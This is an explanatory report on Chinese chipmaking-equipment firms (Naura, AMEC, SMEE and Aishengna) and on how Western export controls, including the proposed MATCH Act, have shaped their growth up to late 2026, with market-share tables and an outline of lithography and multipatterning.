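# Chinese chip-tool makers (Naura, AMEC, SMEE) and how long equipment export controls can hold

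## Chipmaking tools and the export controls on them, 2019 to 2026

Toolmakers build the machines that chip factories, or fabs, use to turn silicon wafers into chips. Since 2019 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of the most capable of these machines to China, mainly to limit the advanced chips it can make for artificial intelligence and for its armed forces. China has backed its own toolmakers, including Naura and AMEC, which build machines that etch wafers and deposit films on them, and SMEE, which builds machines that print circuits. How long the restrictions can hold depends on how fast Chinese toolmakers learn to replace foreign machines, and on how many foreign machines China can still buy until then.

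### How a fab makes one layer

A fab builds a chip one patterned layer at a time. A deposition tool lays a thin film on the wafer, and another machine coats the film with photoresist, a polymer that reacts to light. A scanner then projects the circuit pattern onto the resist, a step called lithography. A developer washes away part of the resist, and an etch tool, usually using plasma, removes the film where the resist is gone. The fab strips the remaining resist, cleans the wafer, measures the result and begins the next layer. An advanced chip has dozens of layers and takes many hundreds of steps.

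Few companies make each kind of machine. ASML of the Netherlands leads in lithography, with Nikon and Canon of Japan far behind. Lam Research and Applied Materials of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan dominate etch. The same three lead in deposition, where the Dutch firm ASM International is strong in films laid down one atomic layer at a time. Tokyo Electron sells most of the machines that coat and develop resist, Screen of Japan leads in cleaning, and KLA of the United States leads in measurement and inspection. Several of these machines are chokepoints because few suppliers can make them and a buyer who loses access cannot quickly replace them.

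### Reaching 7 nm without EUV

The smallest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) that a scanner can print in a single exposure is about k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures the cone of light that the lens can focus, and k₁ is a process factor with a physical minimum of 0.25. The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193 nm light. Immersion DUV scanners send this light through a layer of water, which raises NA from about 0.93 to 1.35. The formula then gives a minimum half-pitch of 36 nm, and ASML rates its immersion machines at 38 nm, or a pitch of 76 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which only ASML sells, use 13.5 nm light and print far finer patterns in a single exposure.

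A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, and its name no longer gives the size of any one feature. In the 7 nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, the tightest metal wires repeat every 40 nm and the transistor fins every 30 nm. Immersion DUV cannot print either pattern in one exposure. TSMC launched the process in 2018 without EUV by using multipatterning, which builds one fine layer from several exposures or from extra etch and deposition steps. The version that uses spacers works as follows.

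1. The scanner prints lines at a pitch of 80 nm, and an etch tool transfers them into a sacrificial film.
2. A deposition tool coats the tops, the sides and the gaps of these lines with an even film.
3. An etch tool cuts straight down, clearing the film from the flat surfaces and leaving it on the side walls.
4. Another etch removes the original lines. Two thin walls now stand where each line stood, at a pitch of 40 nm.
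5. The fab etches the pattern of the walls into the layer below, then returns to the scanner to print the cuts that divide long lines into separate pieces.

A second round of steps 2 to 4 halves the pitch again, so lines printed 120 nm apart can yield fins 30 nm apart. The scanner prints only the starting lines and the cuts. Etch and deposition tools do the rest, so a fab without EUV needs more of them to produce the same number of wafers. Naura and AMEC have grown in this part of the market.

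The other common method splits a dense pattern between two masks, exposing and etching each in turn. It requires low overlay, which is the error in aligning one printed layer with another. If the second set of lines lands a few nanometres off, wires touch or fail to connect. Export rules also use overlay to distinguish one immersion scanner from another.

All this costs time and yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A layer that needs three exposures takes three times the scanner capacity. Every added step is also another chance of a defect. If 100 extra steps each spoil one chip in a thousand, about 10% of the chips are lost. Large chips suffer most, because each offers more area for a defect to hit. In the simplest model of yield, 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre leave 90% of phone-sized chips of 1 cm² working, but only 45% of AI chips of 8 cm². Double the defects and the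 figures fall to 82% and 20%. (Designers recover some of the loss by switching off faulty parts of a chip.)

AI chipmakers cannot easily avoid advanced nodes. A scanner exposes a field of at most about 858 mm², and the largest AI processors already nearly fill it, so fitting more transistors on one die requires making them smaller. Nvidia's V100, made on a 12 nm process, held 21 billion transistors on 815 mm², while its successor, the A100, held 54 billion on 826 mm² at 7 nm. Smaller transistors also use less energy per operation, which matters in a data centre with a fixed power supply. A country that cannot buy such chips has to make them, and a government that controls the tools can limit how many it makes.

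### The controls in order

The first restriction blocked the sale of a single EUV scanner, which SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had ordered from ASML. The Dutch government granted ASML an export licence in 2018 but let it lapse in 2019, after the US government lobbied against the sale. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. In 2019, Chinese chipmakers could still buy every DUV scanner and nearly all etch and deposition equipment.

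In December 2020 the US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive goods under US export jurisdiction. The department presumed it would deny licences only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Most tools can be used at several nodes, so this policy covered few of them.

The rules of October 2022 were much broader. As well as limiting AI chips, they required a licence to send any item under US jurisdiction to a Chinese fab that made logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, DRAM at 18 nm or below, or flash memory of 128 layers or more. They barred American citizens and residents from supporting such fabs without a licence, and restricted exports of American goods for developing chip tools in China. In December 2022 the Commerce Department added SMEE to the Entity List. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could still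 sell China most of the equipment that American companies could not.

Japan and the Netherlands both expanded their export controls in 2023. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list from July, covering cleaning, deposition, lithography, etch and inspection. Exporters need individual licences for most destinations outside a group of trusted countries, and officials decide case by case. The list does not mention China. The Dutch rule took effect in September and covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners, plus certain deposition tools. It did not cover two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, both of which can make 7 nm chips by multipatterning. Also in September, the analysis firm TechInsights found a 7 nm processor from SMIC inside a Huawei phone.

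In October 2023, the United States extended its controls to those two models by claiming jurisdiction over scanners with any American content, but only when the buyer was an advanced fab. Other Chinese fabs could still order them. In September 2024, the Dutch government took back licensing of both models but did not ban their sale.

The US rules of December 2024 added controls on 24 types of equipment, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory that supplies data to AI processors), and put 140 more names on the Entity List. These included Naura and SiCarrier, a toolmaker with links to Huawei, but not AMEC. The Pentagon had placed AMEC on a separate list of Chinese military companies in January 2024 and took it off that December, after the company sued. The new rules also extended US jurisdiction to more foreign-made tools, but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands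 and other partners.

### What China could still buy

China's purchases of chipmaking tools rose through these years. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, in *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), counted $38 billion of sales to China in 2024 by the five largest foreign toolmakers: Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. That was 66% more than in 2022 and about 39% of the five companies' combined revenue. Much of the equipment went to fabs that make older types of chips, and some was stockpiled ahead of further rules. The total is a poor measure of China's capacity to make advanced chips, but it shows that the controls left most of the trade legal.

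Many export controls apply to named firms or particular fabs, but an immersion scanner sold for 28 nm work can also print 7 nm layers. Once the scanner is in China, the exporter has little means of checking which chips it is used to make. The December 2024 rules included a warning to exporters about fabs physically connected to an advanced fab, for instance by a bridge.

The export controls also leave gaps in parts and servicing. A Chinese etch tool may contain foreign power generators, valves, pumps or ceramic chucks, and the Netherlands and Japan adopted no equivalent of the American rule on goods bound for Chinese toolmakers. Scanners and etchers drift out of adjustment and need new parts and software. American engineers left the advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022, but ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep sending non-American staff.

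### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, Republicans and Democrats introduced a bill to close these gaps, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its Senate sponsors promised to end "servicing and entity-specific loopholes" (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026).

As introduced, the bill would ban any tool or component from the whole of China if China and the other "countries of concern" do not make it "in high volume" with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. From the start, the ban would cover all immersion DUV scanners, whatever their overlay, as well as cryogenic etch tools, cobalt deposition tools and tools that make vertical connections through stacked chips. Foreign-owned fabs already operating in China would be exempt.

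A separate ban would block all items under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, from going to any facility of a Chinese toolmaker, any facility of five chip companies, or any advanced fab in China except, again, existing foreign-owned ones. The operative text names Huawei and Hua Hong, and includes SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC by reference to the defence act for fiscal 2023. AMEC would lose its present advantage over Naura, since the ban covers toolmakers whether or not they are on the Entity List. The government would also refuse licences for servicing at all these sites, including remote help, software updates, training and advice on process adjustments.

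Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If any did not, Washington would impose its own on exports from that country. The legal basis is a definition of jurisdiction that covers any foreign product containing any controlled American content, or a chip presumably made with American technology. That includes nearly all modern machines. Washington could also restrict essential components, such as DUV light sources, many of which ASML gets from a subsidiary in San Diego.

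The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). By then, the sponsor had rewritten the bill and softened several terms (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026).

| | As introduced, 2 April | Committee text, 22 April |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus 90 at most | 240 days, plus 60 at most |
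| Licences for listed equipment | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Denial | Licence required |
| Named chipmakers | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, where US end-user or end-use controls already applied on 1 January 2026 |
| Chinese toolmakers | All | All |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

Huawei and Hua Hong would still face the ban at any fab where they make advanced chips. The rewrite also dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic etch tools, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports, but kept the countrywide approach to DUV lithography.

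The test in the April bill was whether China could make a comparable tool "as of the date of the enactment". The committee text omits those words and requires a new review every year, so a tool outside the fixed minimum list could be removed from the American controls once a Chinese firm such as Naura or AMEC makes a comparable one in volume.

The bill had not become law by 5 December 2026. Its sponsors were trying to attach it to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate's version included the bill by late August (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed, and congressional leaders expected to release the combined text within days (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales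 to China*). Faisal gives the allies' deadline as 150 days rather than the House committee's 240, and describes a licence requirement for servicing instead of the outright ban.

The Dutch government objects to the bill's principle as well as its cost. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all, according to Quell (2026) in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. A day earlier, in Beijing, foreign minister Tom Berendsen had said his government was working to stop the bill. *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (The News International, 2026) quotes him rejecting "unilateral decisions that have extraterritorial effect". EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said on 30 November that controls between allies "must be agreed,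 not imposed", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. ASML could face penalties from either the US or China, because Chinese regulations of April 2026, also cited in that article, allow countermeasures against foreign laws of this kind.

China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales this year, and JPMorgan estimates that the MATCH Act's controls would cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). The article quotes a senior European official as saying that when the EU complained, the White House called the bill an initiative of Congress alone. If the bill passes, the Commerce Department will still have to write the regulations and decide which allies have done enough.

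## Naura and AMEC in etch and deposition

AMEC and Naura make nearly all the etch tools that Chinese fabs buy from Chinese suppliers. *China Semicap* (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), a yearly count for the broker Bernstein, gives AMEC 47% and Naura 48% of those sales in 2025. In deposition, Naura had 65% of Chinese suppliers' sales and AMEC had 3%. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, each company had roughly 1% or less of the world market for dry (plasma) etch tools in 2019, and all Chinese firms together had 2% of the world market for deposition tools.

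### What they make and where it runs

Engineers who had worked at Lam Research and Applied Materials founded AMEC in 2004. Its etchers turn gas into a plasma inside a vacuum chamber and drive charged particles at the wafer. AMEC builds both common kinds of etcher. One holds the plasma between two plates and gives the particles high energy, which suits hard insulating films and deep holes. The other uses a coil and lower energies, which allows finer control over silicon and metal. By October 2026 the company had developed 26 types of etcher and 24 other types of tool, mostly for thin films, according to *中微公司前三季营收首破百亿，净利暴涨超241%* (杨, 2026).

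Naura, a state-backed company founded in 2001, makes a broader range of tools. Besides etch and deposition tools, it makes furnaces, cleaning tools, ion implanters (which shoot impurities into silicon to change its conductivity) and machines that coat wafers with resist or bond them together. *5000亿市值半导体设备龙头发半年报* (黄, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 Naura had delivered more than 1,000 vertical furnaces and more than 1,000 physical vapour deposition machines, which knock atoms off a solid target onto the wafer. Deliveries on that scale suggest routine commercial use, though they do not show at which nodes.

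The evidence on advanced nodes is thinner. Before a fab buys a tool in quantity, it must qualify it by running wafers through it for months and comparing the results with those from its existing machines. AMEC has passed that test at leading Chinese chipmakers, including the flash memory maker YMTC, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026). The company says that fabs use its etchers in high-volume manufacturing for several critical steps in advanced logic and memory chips (第一财经's *中微公司：前三季度净利润41.34亿元，同比增长241.31%* (2026)). It also reports more than 9,300 of its chambers in production on over 220 lines, but one machine can hold several chambers, and the total covers every node. AMEC also says it offers etchers for over 95% of applications, but a fab may still choose a foreign machine for the same step.

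China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) says AMEC's etchers are "reportedly" used on 5 nm production lines, but does not name the fab or the process step. Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS with data up to late 2024, found Chinese tools "almost exclusively confined to legacy nodes". By April 2026, TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) credited the leading firms with early tools capable of 7 nm. SMIC does not disclose how many steps of its 7 nm process run on Chinese machines, so the safest reading is that Naura and AMEC are established at mature nodes and in memory, and that their tools are used for some steps in advanced logic.

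### Revenue and rank

The two companies reported the following revenue, in billions of yuan.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naura | 4.1 | 6.1 | 9.7 | 14.7 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| AMEC | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 9.1 | 12.4 |

Naura's revenue was RMB 27.14 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with RMB 6.05 billion in all of 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*. The broker's note *营收端持续高增长，新品影响短期毛利率* (2026) puts full-year revenue at RMB 39.35 billion and reports that sales of chip equipment grew by more than half. Total revenue overstates Naura's size as a chip toolmaker because the company also sells electronic components and machines for the solar and battery industries. Industry sources told CSIS that solar and batteries brought in about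 18% of revenue.

Naura's revenue growth slowed from 25% in the first half of 2026 to 1.3% in the third quarter, which left nine-month revenue at RMB 31.47 billion, up 15%. The company said orders were still growing but a shortage of certain materials had delayed deliveries, according to 证券时报's *订单规模扩大 半导体设备商业绩频报喜* (2026). AMEC's revenue rose 17% in the third quarter and 28% over the nine months, to RMB 10.33 billion. Its net profit more than tripled, rising by RMB 2.9 billion, but much of the increase came from investment gains. 每日经济新闻's *中微公司：第三季度净利润同比增长159%* (2026) puts the rise in those gains at about RMB 1.6 billion before tax.

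Naura rose from eighth in the world in 2022 to fifth in 2025 in a ranking of toolmakers by sales from the Japanese research firm Global Net, cited by China Daily, and AMEC entered at 13th. Naura's fifth place is doubtful because the ranking appears to leave out KLA, placing only ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron ahead of Naura. KLA's China sales of $4.01 billion made up 33% of its revenue in fiscal 2025, which implies a total of about $12 billion. That is more than twice Naura's roughly $5.5 billion, so Naura would be sixth at best with KLA included.

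### Why the share figures differ

Estimates of Chinese toolmakers' market share range from 7% to about 40%, mostly because analysts measure different markets. CSET measures their share of world sales. Bernstein and Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* measure the localisation rate, which is their share of what Chinese fabs buy.

| Source | Share of what | Dry etch | Deposition | All tools |
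|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | World sales, 2024 | 11% | 7% | |
| Lin and colleagues | Chinese purchases, 2025 | 31% | 27% | 21% |
| Yole Group | Chinese purchases, 2025 | Over 30% (with cleaning) | Over 30% | |
| Reuters, citing Deutsche Bank | Chinese purchases, 2026 (forecast, four firms) | | | 25–30% |
| Tom's Hardware, citing DigiTimes | Equipment in use at Chinese fabs, 2025 | | | 35% |

Estimates of Chinese toolmakers' shares of the world and Chinese markets are more consistent than they look. CSIS found that these firms supplied 3.2% of the world's equipment in 2023 and 9.6% of the equipment bought in China. If they sell almost only at home, China was about a third of the world market, and their world shares of 7% in deposition and 11% in dry etch equal about 21% and 33% of Chinese purchases. Bernstein's figures for the following year are 27% and 31%.

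The market size used in an estimate affects the Chinese share just as much. Deutsche Bank's forecast implies that Naura, AMEC, the deposition specialist Piotech and ACM Research, which is strongest in cleaning, will together sell $7 billion to $8.4 billion of equipment, or 25% to 30% of a $28 billion market. Yole Group puts China's market for all chip equipment at $46.7 billion in 2025, and the same sales would be only 15% to 18% of that. Deutsche Bank's estimate for all Chinese suppliers approaches 40%, but it excludes lithography and measurement, the two areas where they are weakest.

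DigiTimes' 35% is harder to reconcile with the other figures. A fab's machines accumulate from past purchases, so the domestic share of their value can hardly exceed the highest domestic share of spending in any year. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers received only 16% of spending in 2024 and 21% in 2025. DigiTimes may be counting machines instead of their value, which would give a cheap cleaning tool the same weight as a scanner.

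### Why fabs could switch

A fab can replace its etch and deposition tools one step at a time, because each step has its own recipe and tolerances. It can try a Chinese etcher on an undemanding step, such as opening a wide contact in an upper layer, and compare the wafers with those from a Lam machine. The fab can keep using the Lam machine if the trial fails. A successful trial gives the toolmaker revenue and production data, and it can then try a harder step. Fabs can't introduce a new scanner this gradually, because its lens, wafer stage and light source must all work to specification before it prints even one useful layer. This is one reason Chinese toolmakers' share of the lithography market remains so low.

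CSET's figures fit this account. Chinese-owned firms held 35% of the world market for dry stripping of resist in 2024, level with Japan. That market is only $300 million, and its leading supplier is Mattson, an American firm that a Chinese investor bought in 2016. In physical vapour deposition, Naura's share rose from 1% to 10% in five years. In atomic layer deposition, which matters most at advanced nodes, China gained no share and held less than 1%.

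Testing an unproven machine uses up wafers and engineers' time, so a fab needs a reason to try one, such as a lower price or fear of losing foreign suppliers. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights told Reuters that Chinese tools can cost 20% to 30% less than comparable foreign ones. In 2019 YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on it, and YMTC formed several new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers.

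Government pressure adds to both. Tom's Hardware reports an unofficial rule that chipmakers adding capacity must buy at least 50% of the equipment from domestic suppliers, and says YMTC's third fab in Wuhan has already passed that mark. Beijing has not published such a rule. Bernstein puts the average domestic share of equipment spending at 21% for 2025, so the rule must be recent, have wide exceptions, or count something other than money.

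### Where the two firms fall short

Chinese toolmakers have yet to master the hardest steps, such as atomic layer deposition. AMEC's tools for epitaxy, which grows crystalline films on the wafer, were still being tested by customers in October 2026. AMEC says its etchers for very deep, narrow holes are steadily improving in production, but that doesn't show how they compare with Lam's best. TrendForce identifies the lack of a deep feedback loop with fabs as the main barrier at advanced nodes. A toolmaker learns why a process loses yield only by working on it with the chipmaker, and Lam and Applied Materials have done that with TSMC, Samsung and Intel for decades.

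Chinese suppliers are also weak in measurement and inspection, where their share of Chinese purchases is 10% by Bernstein's estimate and about 12% by Yole's. This holds back the rest of the fab, because engineers tuning a new etcher need accurate measurements to see what it has done.

Naura and AMEC also depend on outside suppliers for parts, and since October 2022 they have been unable to buy many American ones legally. Naura's statement on its delayed deliveries does not name the scarce materials or mention export controls, so it is weak evidence that the controls are limiting its supply of parts. According to 凤凰网's *北方华创涨停* (2026), Naura's inventory had reached RMB 33.9 billion by the end of September, more than its revenue for the first nine months of the year. This inventory may include parts bought ahead of further controls as well as finished machines awaiting customers' approval.

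Naura's gross margin fell from 42.9% in 2024 to 40.1% in 2025, according to the broker's note *加速研发刻蚀、薄膜等设备，外延收购芯源微、国泰真空* (2026). It was 39.4% for the first nine months of 2026. The company attributes the latest decline to the cost of upgrading parts while customers test new products, and to discounts for some bulk buyers. Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham quoted by Tom's Hardware, blames Chinese vendors for undercutting one another. Yole Group describes the rapid emergence of equipment start-ups as a source of uncertainty, and the larger firms have begun to buy smaller ones. Piotech's gross margin, by contrast, rose by more than eight percentage points in the first nine months of 2026 as it moved new machines into volume production.

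### The Samsung and SK Hynix tests

Foreign chipmakers could give the Chinese firms the experience and reputation they lack. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that Samsung and SK Hynix were evaluating AMEC etchers for their memory fabs in China. Two of the people said the tests had begun about two years earlier, when the companies were unsure whether Washington would keep letting them bring in American tools. Washington withdrew their standing permission in 2025 and replaced it with a licence for 2026 only. The companies reportedly wanted AMEC as a backup for maintaining and upgrading existing lines, in case they lost service or spare parts for their Western machines.

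Samsung said it had not tested AMEC equipment for its Chinese factory and had not considered doing so. SK Hynix at first declined to comment, but a day later Evertiq's *Samsung och SK Hynix testar kinesisk halvledarutrustning* (2026) reported that both companies rejected Reuters' account. In July, *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls* (Chen, 2026) had reported that both were gradually replacing some Chinese-made tools with tools from South Korea, the United States and elsewhere. Even if Reuters' sources are right, neither company had decided to use the etchers more widely, so the reported tests do not count as qualified use.

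### Whether the controls caused the growth

CSIS's Allen argues that Beijing set out to replace foreign tools well before Washington restricted them. In a 2015 roadmap, the Chinese government called for domestic suppliers to provide half of the equipment for 90–32 nm processes by 2020 and 30% of the equipment for 20–14 nm by 2025. The state's chip investment fund invested in AMEC in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Allen also found that research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. He thinks the controls increased China's desire for local tools, but that the 2022 and 2023 controls also made those tools harder to build by cutting off American parts and expertise.

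CSET gives the controls more credit, concluding that they have "almost certainly" contributed to higher demand for Chinese equipment. Some of the timing supports this. China's share of the world market for machines that polish wafers flat rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, and Piotech gained nearly all of its market share in chemical vapour deposition in 2023 and 2024.

Naura and AMEC show no such break. Naura's revenue grew by an average of 54% a year from 2019 to 2022 and 39% a year from 2022 to 2025. AMEC's grew by 35% and 38% a year over the same periods. Its chairman gives a similar average, more than 35% a year since 2012, in China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because toolmakers often book revenue months after delivery, so some sales from 2023 reflect orders placed before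 October 2022. Some controls were also already in place in the earlier period, since SMIC was added to the Entity List in 2020.

Bernstein estimates that the overall localisation rate, measured by spending, rose only from about 15% to 16% in 2024, while Chinese fabs were stockpiling foreign machines, and then reached 21% in 2025. Lin and colleagues point out that most foreign dry etch tools are still legal to sell to China. Chinese suppliers' dry etch sales grew 37% in 2025, while Lam's total revenue in China grew 36%. A ban cannot explain most of the Chinese firms' growth, since their largest American competitor grew about as fast in China.

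Fear of a future ban explains more. YMTC started its campaign when no significant American controls applied to it, a year after Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American chips. Fabs also turned to Japan before they turned to local firms. Between 2018 and 2024 Tokyo Electron's revenue in China grew 25% a year, against 15% for Lam and 12% for Applied Materials. Bernstein attributes the difference to fabs giving priority to avoiding American suppliers over buying Chinese. Naura and AMEC would probably have grown anyway because of Beijing's policy and a growing market, but by 2019 the threat of controls had begun to give chipmakers a commercial reason to try their machines sooner.

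## SMEE and the attempts to build a Chinese lithography machine

Chinese toolmakers have made much less progress in lithography than in etch and deposition. ASML had 98.7% of the world market for immersion DUV scanners in 2024 and Nikon had the other 1.3%, according to TechInsights data cited in AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. SMIC has since begun testing a Chinese immersion scanner, and small-scale production has reportedly started, but no chipmaker has confirmed using one in high-volume manufacturing. SMEE, which the state has backed for two decades, has fallen behind firms linked to Huawei.

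### SMEE's machines

SMEE was founded in Shanghai in 2002. The 863 Program, a state scheme for high-technology research, contracted it to build a dry (non-immersion) scanner that used 193 nm light from an argon fluoride (ArF) laser. The project fell well short of its goal, and Beijing launched another lithography programme in 2008.

SMEE's first DUV product, in 2011, used a krypton fluoride (KrF) laser with a longer wavelength of 248 nm. It brought in about $50 million before SMEE discontinued it for lack of interest. In the same year the company built a prototype of the SSA600, a dry ArF scanner for the 90 nm node. SMEE claimed in May 2025 that this machine was in mass production (TrendForce, *China’s SMEE Reportedly Wins RMB 110M Lithography Tool Contract Amid Domestic Push*, 2025), but AI Futures Project found negligible sales. Both accounts could be true if SMEE meant only that it was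 ready to build the machine in quantity. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate such a machine". In October 2026 Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said he had not yet heard of China's ArF scanner being used in mass production (Jo, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, 2026).

The SSA800 is SMEE's immersion scanner for the 28 nm node. In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder announced online that the company had built it, then quickly deleted the post. Claims that it is in mass production spread in 2026, but the evidence is weak and no fab has confirmed using one. In *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, the forum user MortyandRick relays a remark by SMEE representatives at a trade show about "double digit production" of advanced lithography. The remark comes from a screenshot of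 a Twitter post and does not specify a model or customer, and the user recommends waiting for official specifications. In September 2026 Chinese media were still reporting that SMEE was developing a light source for a 28 nm tool with a Beijing supplier, RSLaser, so either the SSA800 was unfinished or any machines already built had imported light sources.

SMEE's commercial success has come from simpler machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* puts its share of the world market for i-line tools, which use 365 nm light from a mercury lamp, at 4%. SMEE also sold many steppers for packaging, where finished chips are connected and enclosed and the patterns are much coarser. In February 2025 it spun this business off as AMIES, which had delivered more than 500 steppers by that August, according to TrendForce's *China's Lithography Push* (2026). Flanders-China's *China's ASML challenger SMEE to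 focus on tool development* notes that the most advanced tools AMIES has proven in production still serve nodes of about 90 nm and above.

In December 2025 the science ministry awarded SMEE a contract for one scanner, the SSC800/10. TMTPost's *Shanghai Micro Electronics Wins Lithography Machine Contract* (2025) puts the price at about 110 million yuan ($15.5 million). The trade site ICsmart found that it was a KrF scanner with a resolution of 110 nm, though some people had taken it for the 28 nm machine because of the "800" in its name.

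### What makes a scanner hard to build

A scanner sweeps a band of light across a mask, the plate that carries the circuit pattern, and a lens projects the pattern onto the wafer at a quarter of its size. The mask and wafer move in step throughout the sweep. One of ASML's current immersion models exposes 330 wafers an hour, or about 11 seconds per wafer and a tenth of a second for each of the wafer's roughly 100 fields.

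Each main component has to be very precise and very stable. The laser fires thousands of pulses a second, and a drift in their energy changes the width of the printed lines. "Building a light source is easy," Lin Qingyuan of Bernstein told the Financial Times, but keeping it stable at high power is difficult. The projection lens contains more than 20 large elements, polished to within about a nanometre of their intended shape. They warm up and distort as light passes through them, so the machine has to correct for this as it prints. The stage that carries the wafer moves at around a metre per second, and the control system must track its position to about a nanometre. In an immersion scanner, the wafer moves under a film of water, where a single bubble can spoil a chip.

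Errors in all these parts add to overlay error, and so do wafer distortions from etch and deposition. The table below compares the published figures.

| | SMEE SSC800/10 | Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner | ASML immersion scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 248 nm, dry | 193 nm, through water | 193 nm, through water |
| Smallest half-pitch in one exposure | 110 nm | Unpublished (intended for the 28 nm node) | 38 nm |
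| Overlay | 15 nm | Unpublished | 2.5 nm |
| Wafers per hour | Unpublished | Unpublished | 330 |

SMEE's overlay is six times ASML's. An error of 15 nm is tolerable on lines 110 nm wide but would ruin 7 nm multipatterning.

Scanner makers, like etcher makers, need a fab to work with, because many faults show up only after thousands of wafers. The fab's engineers also have to work out whether a defect came from the scanner or from another step. TSMC's director for EUV described his company and ASML as "one team" during that work. Chinese toolmakers have had no such partner for most of their history, because fabs that can use ASML machines get better yield and throughput from them than from Chinese ones. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML scanners for three years of expansion, so they have little reason to try an unproven machine. Lin thinks tighter restrictions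 could change this by pushing fabs to work with local suppliers, who would then improve "much faster than expected".

### Yuliangsheng and Aishengna

Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up apparently founded in 2022, built the first Chinese immersion scanner reported to be at a chipmaker. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing it. *SMIC trials homegrown lithography kit* (Ma, 2025) notes that this report relied on two anonymous sources. The machine is meant for the 28 nm node, and SMIC hopes to make 7 nm chips with it by multipatterning. Neither company has disclosed how many wafers the machine has processed or which layers it has printed.

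Tom's Hardware compared the machine to ASML's NXT:1950i of 2008, which was designed for 32 nm chips, and AI Futures Project compared it to ASML's systems of about 2007. In September 2026 UBS put Chinese lithography as a whole at roughly ASML's level in 2004, when ASML shipped its first immersion tool. These comparisons are rough because no overlay or throughput figures have been published, but all of them place the machine well behind ASML's NXT:1980Di of 2015, which can make 7 nm chips and which China has imported in large numbers.

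On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported, citing two anonymous sources, that a state-backed Shanghai company had begun manufacturing immersion scanners. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. ASML's shares fell more than 8% at one point that day.

Two days later, Reuters cited one anonymous source in identifying the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The source said Aishengna had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and that its machine needed more testing and was still far from matching ASML's. Corporate records support parts of this account, according to the Reuters story, which The Straits Times carried as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Aishengna was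 established in August 2023, has registered capital of 7 billion yuan and shares an address with Yuliangsheng. One of its two state-owned shareholders is Shanghai Electric Holding, whose group also has a stake in SMEE. Aishengna has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations.

Later reports conflict with these in three ways.

- **Deliveries.** The Information and Reuters expected deliveries later in 2026. On 30 July, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) said that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines and that fabs were validating them. That would be the whole of the year's reported target by July.
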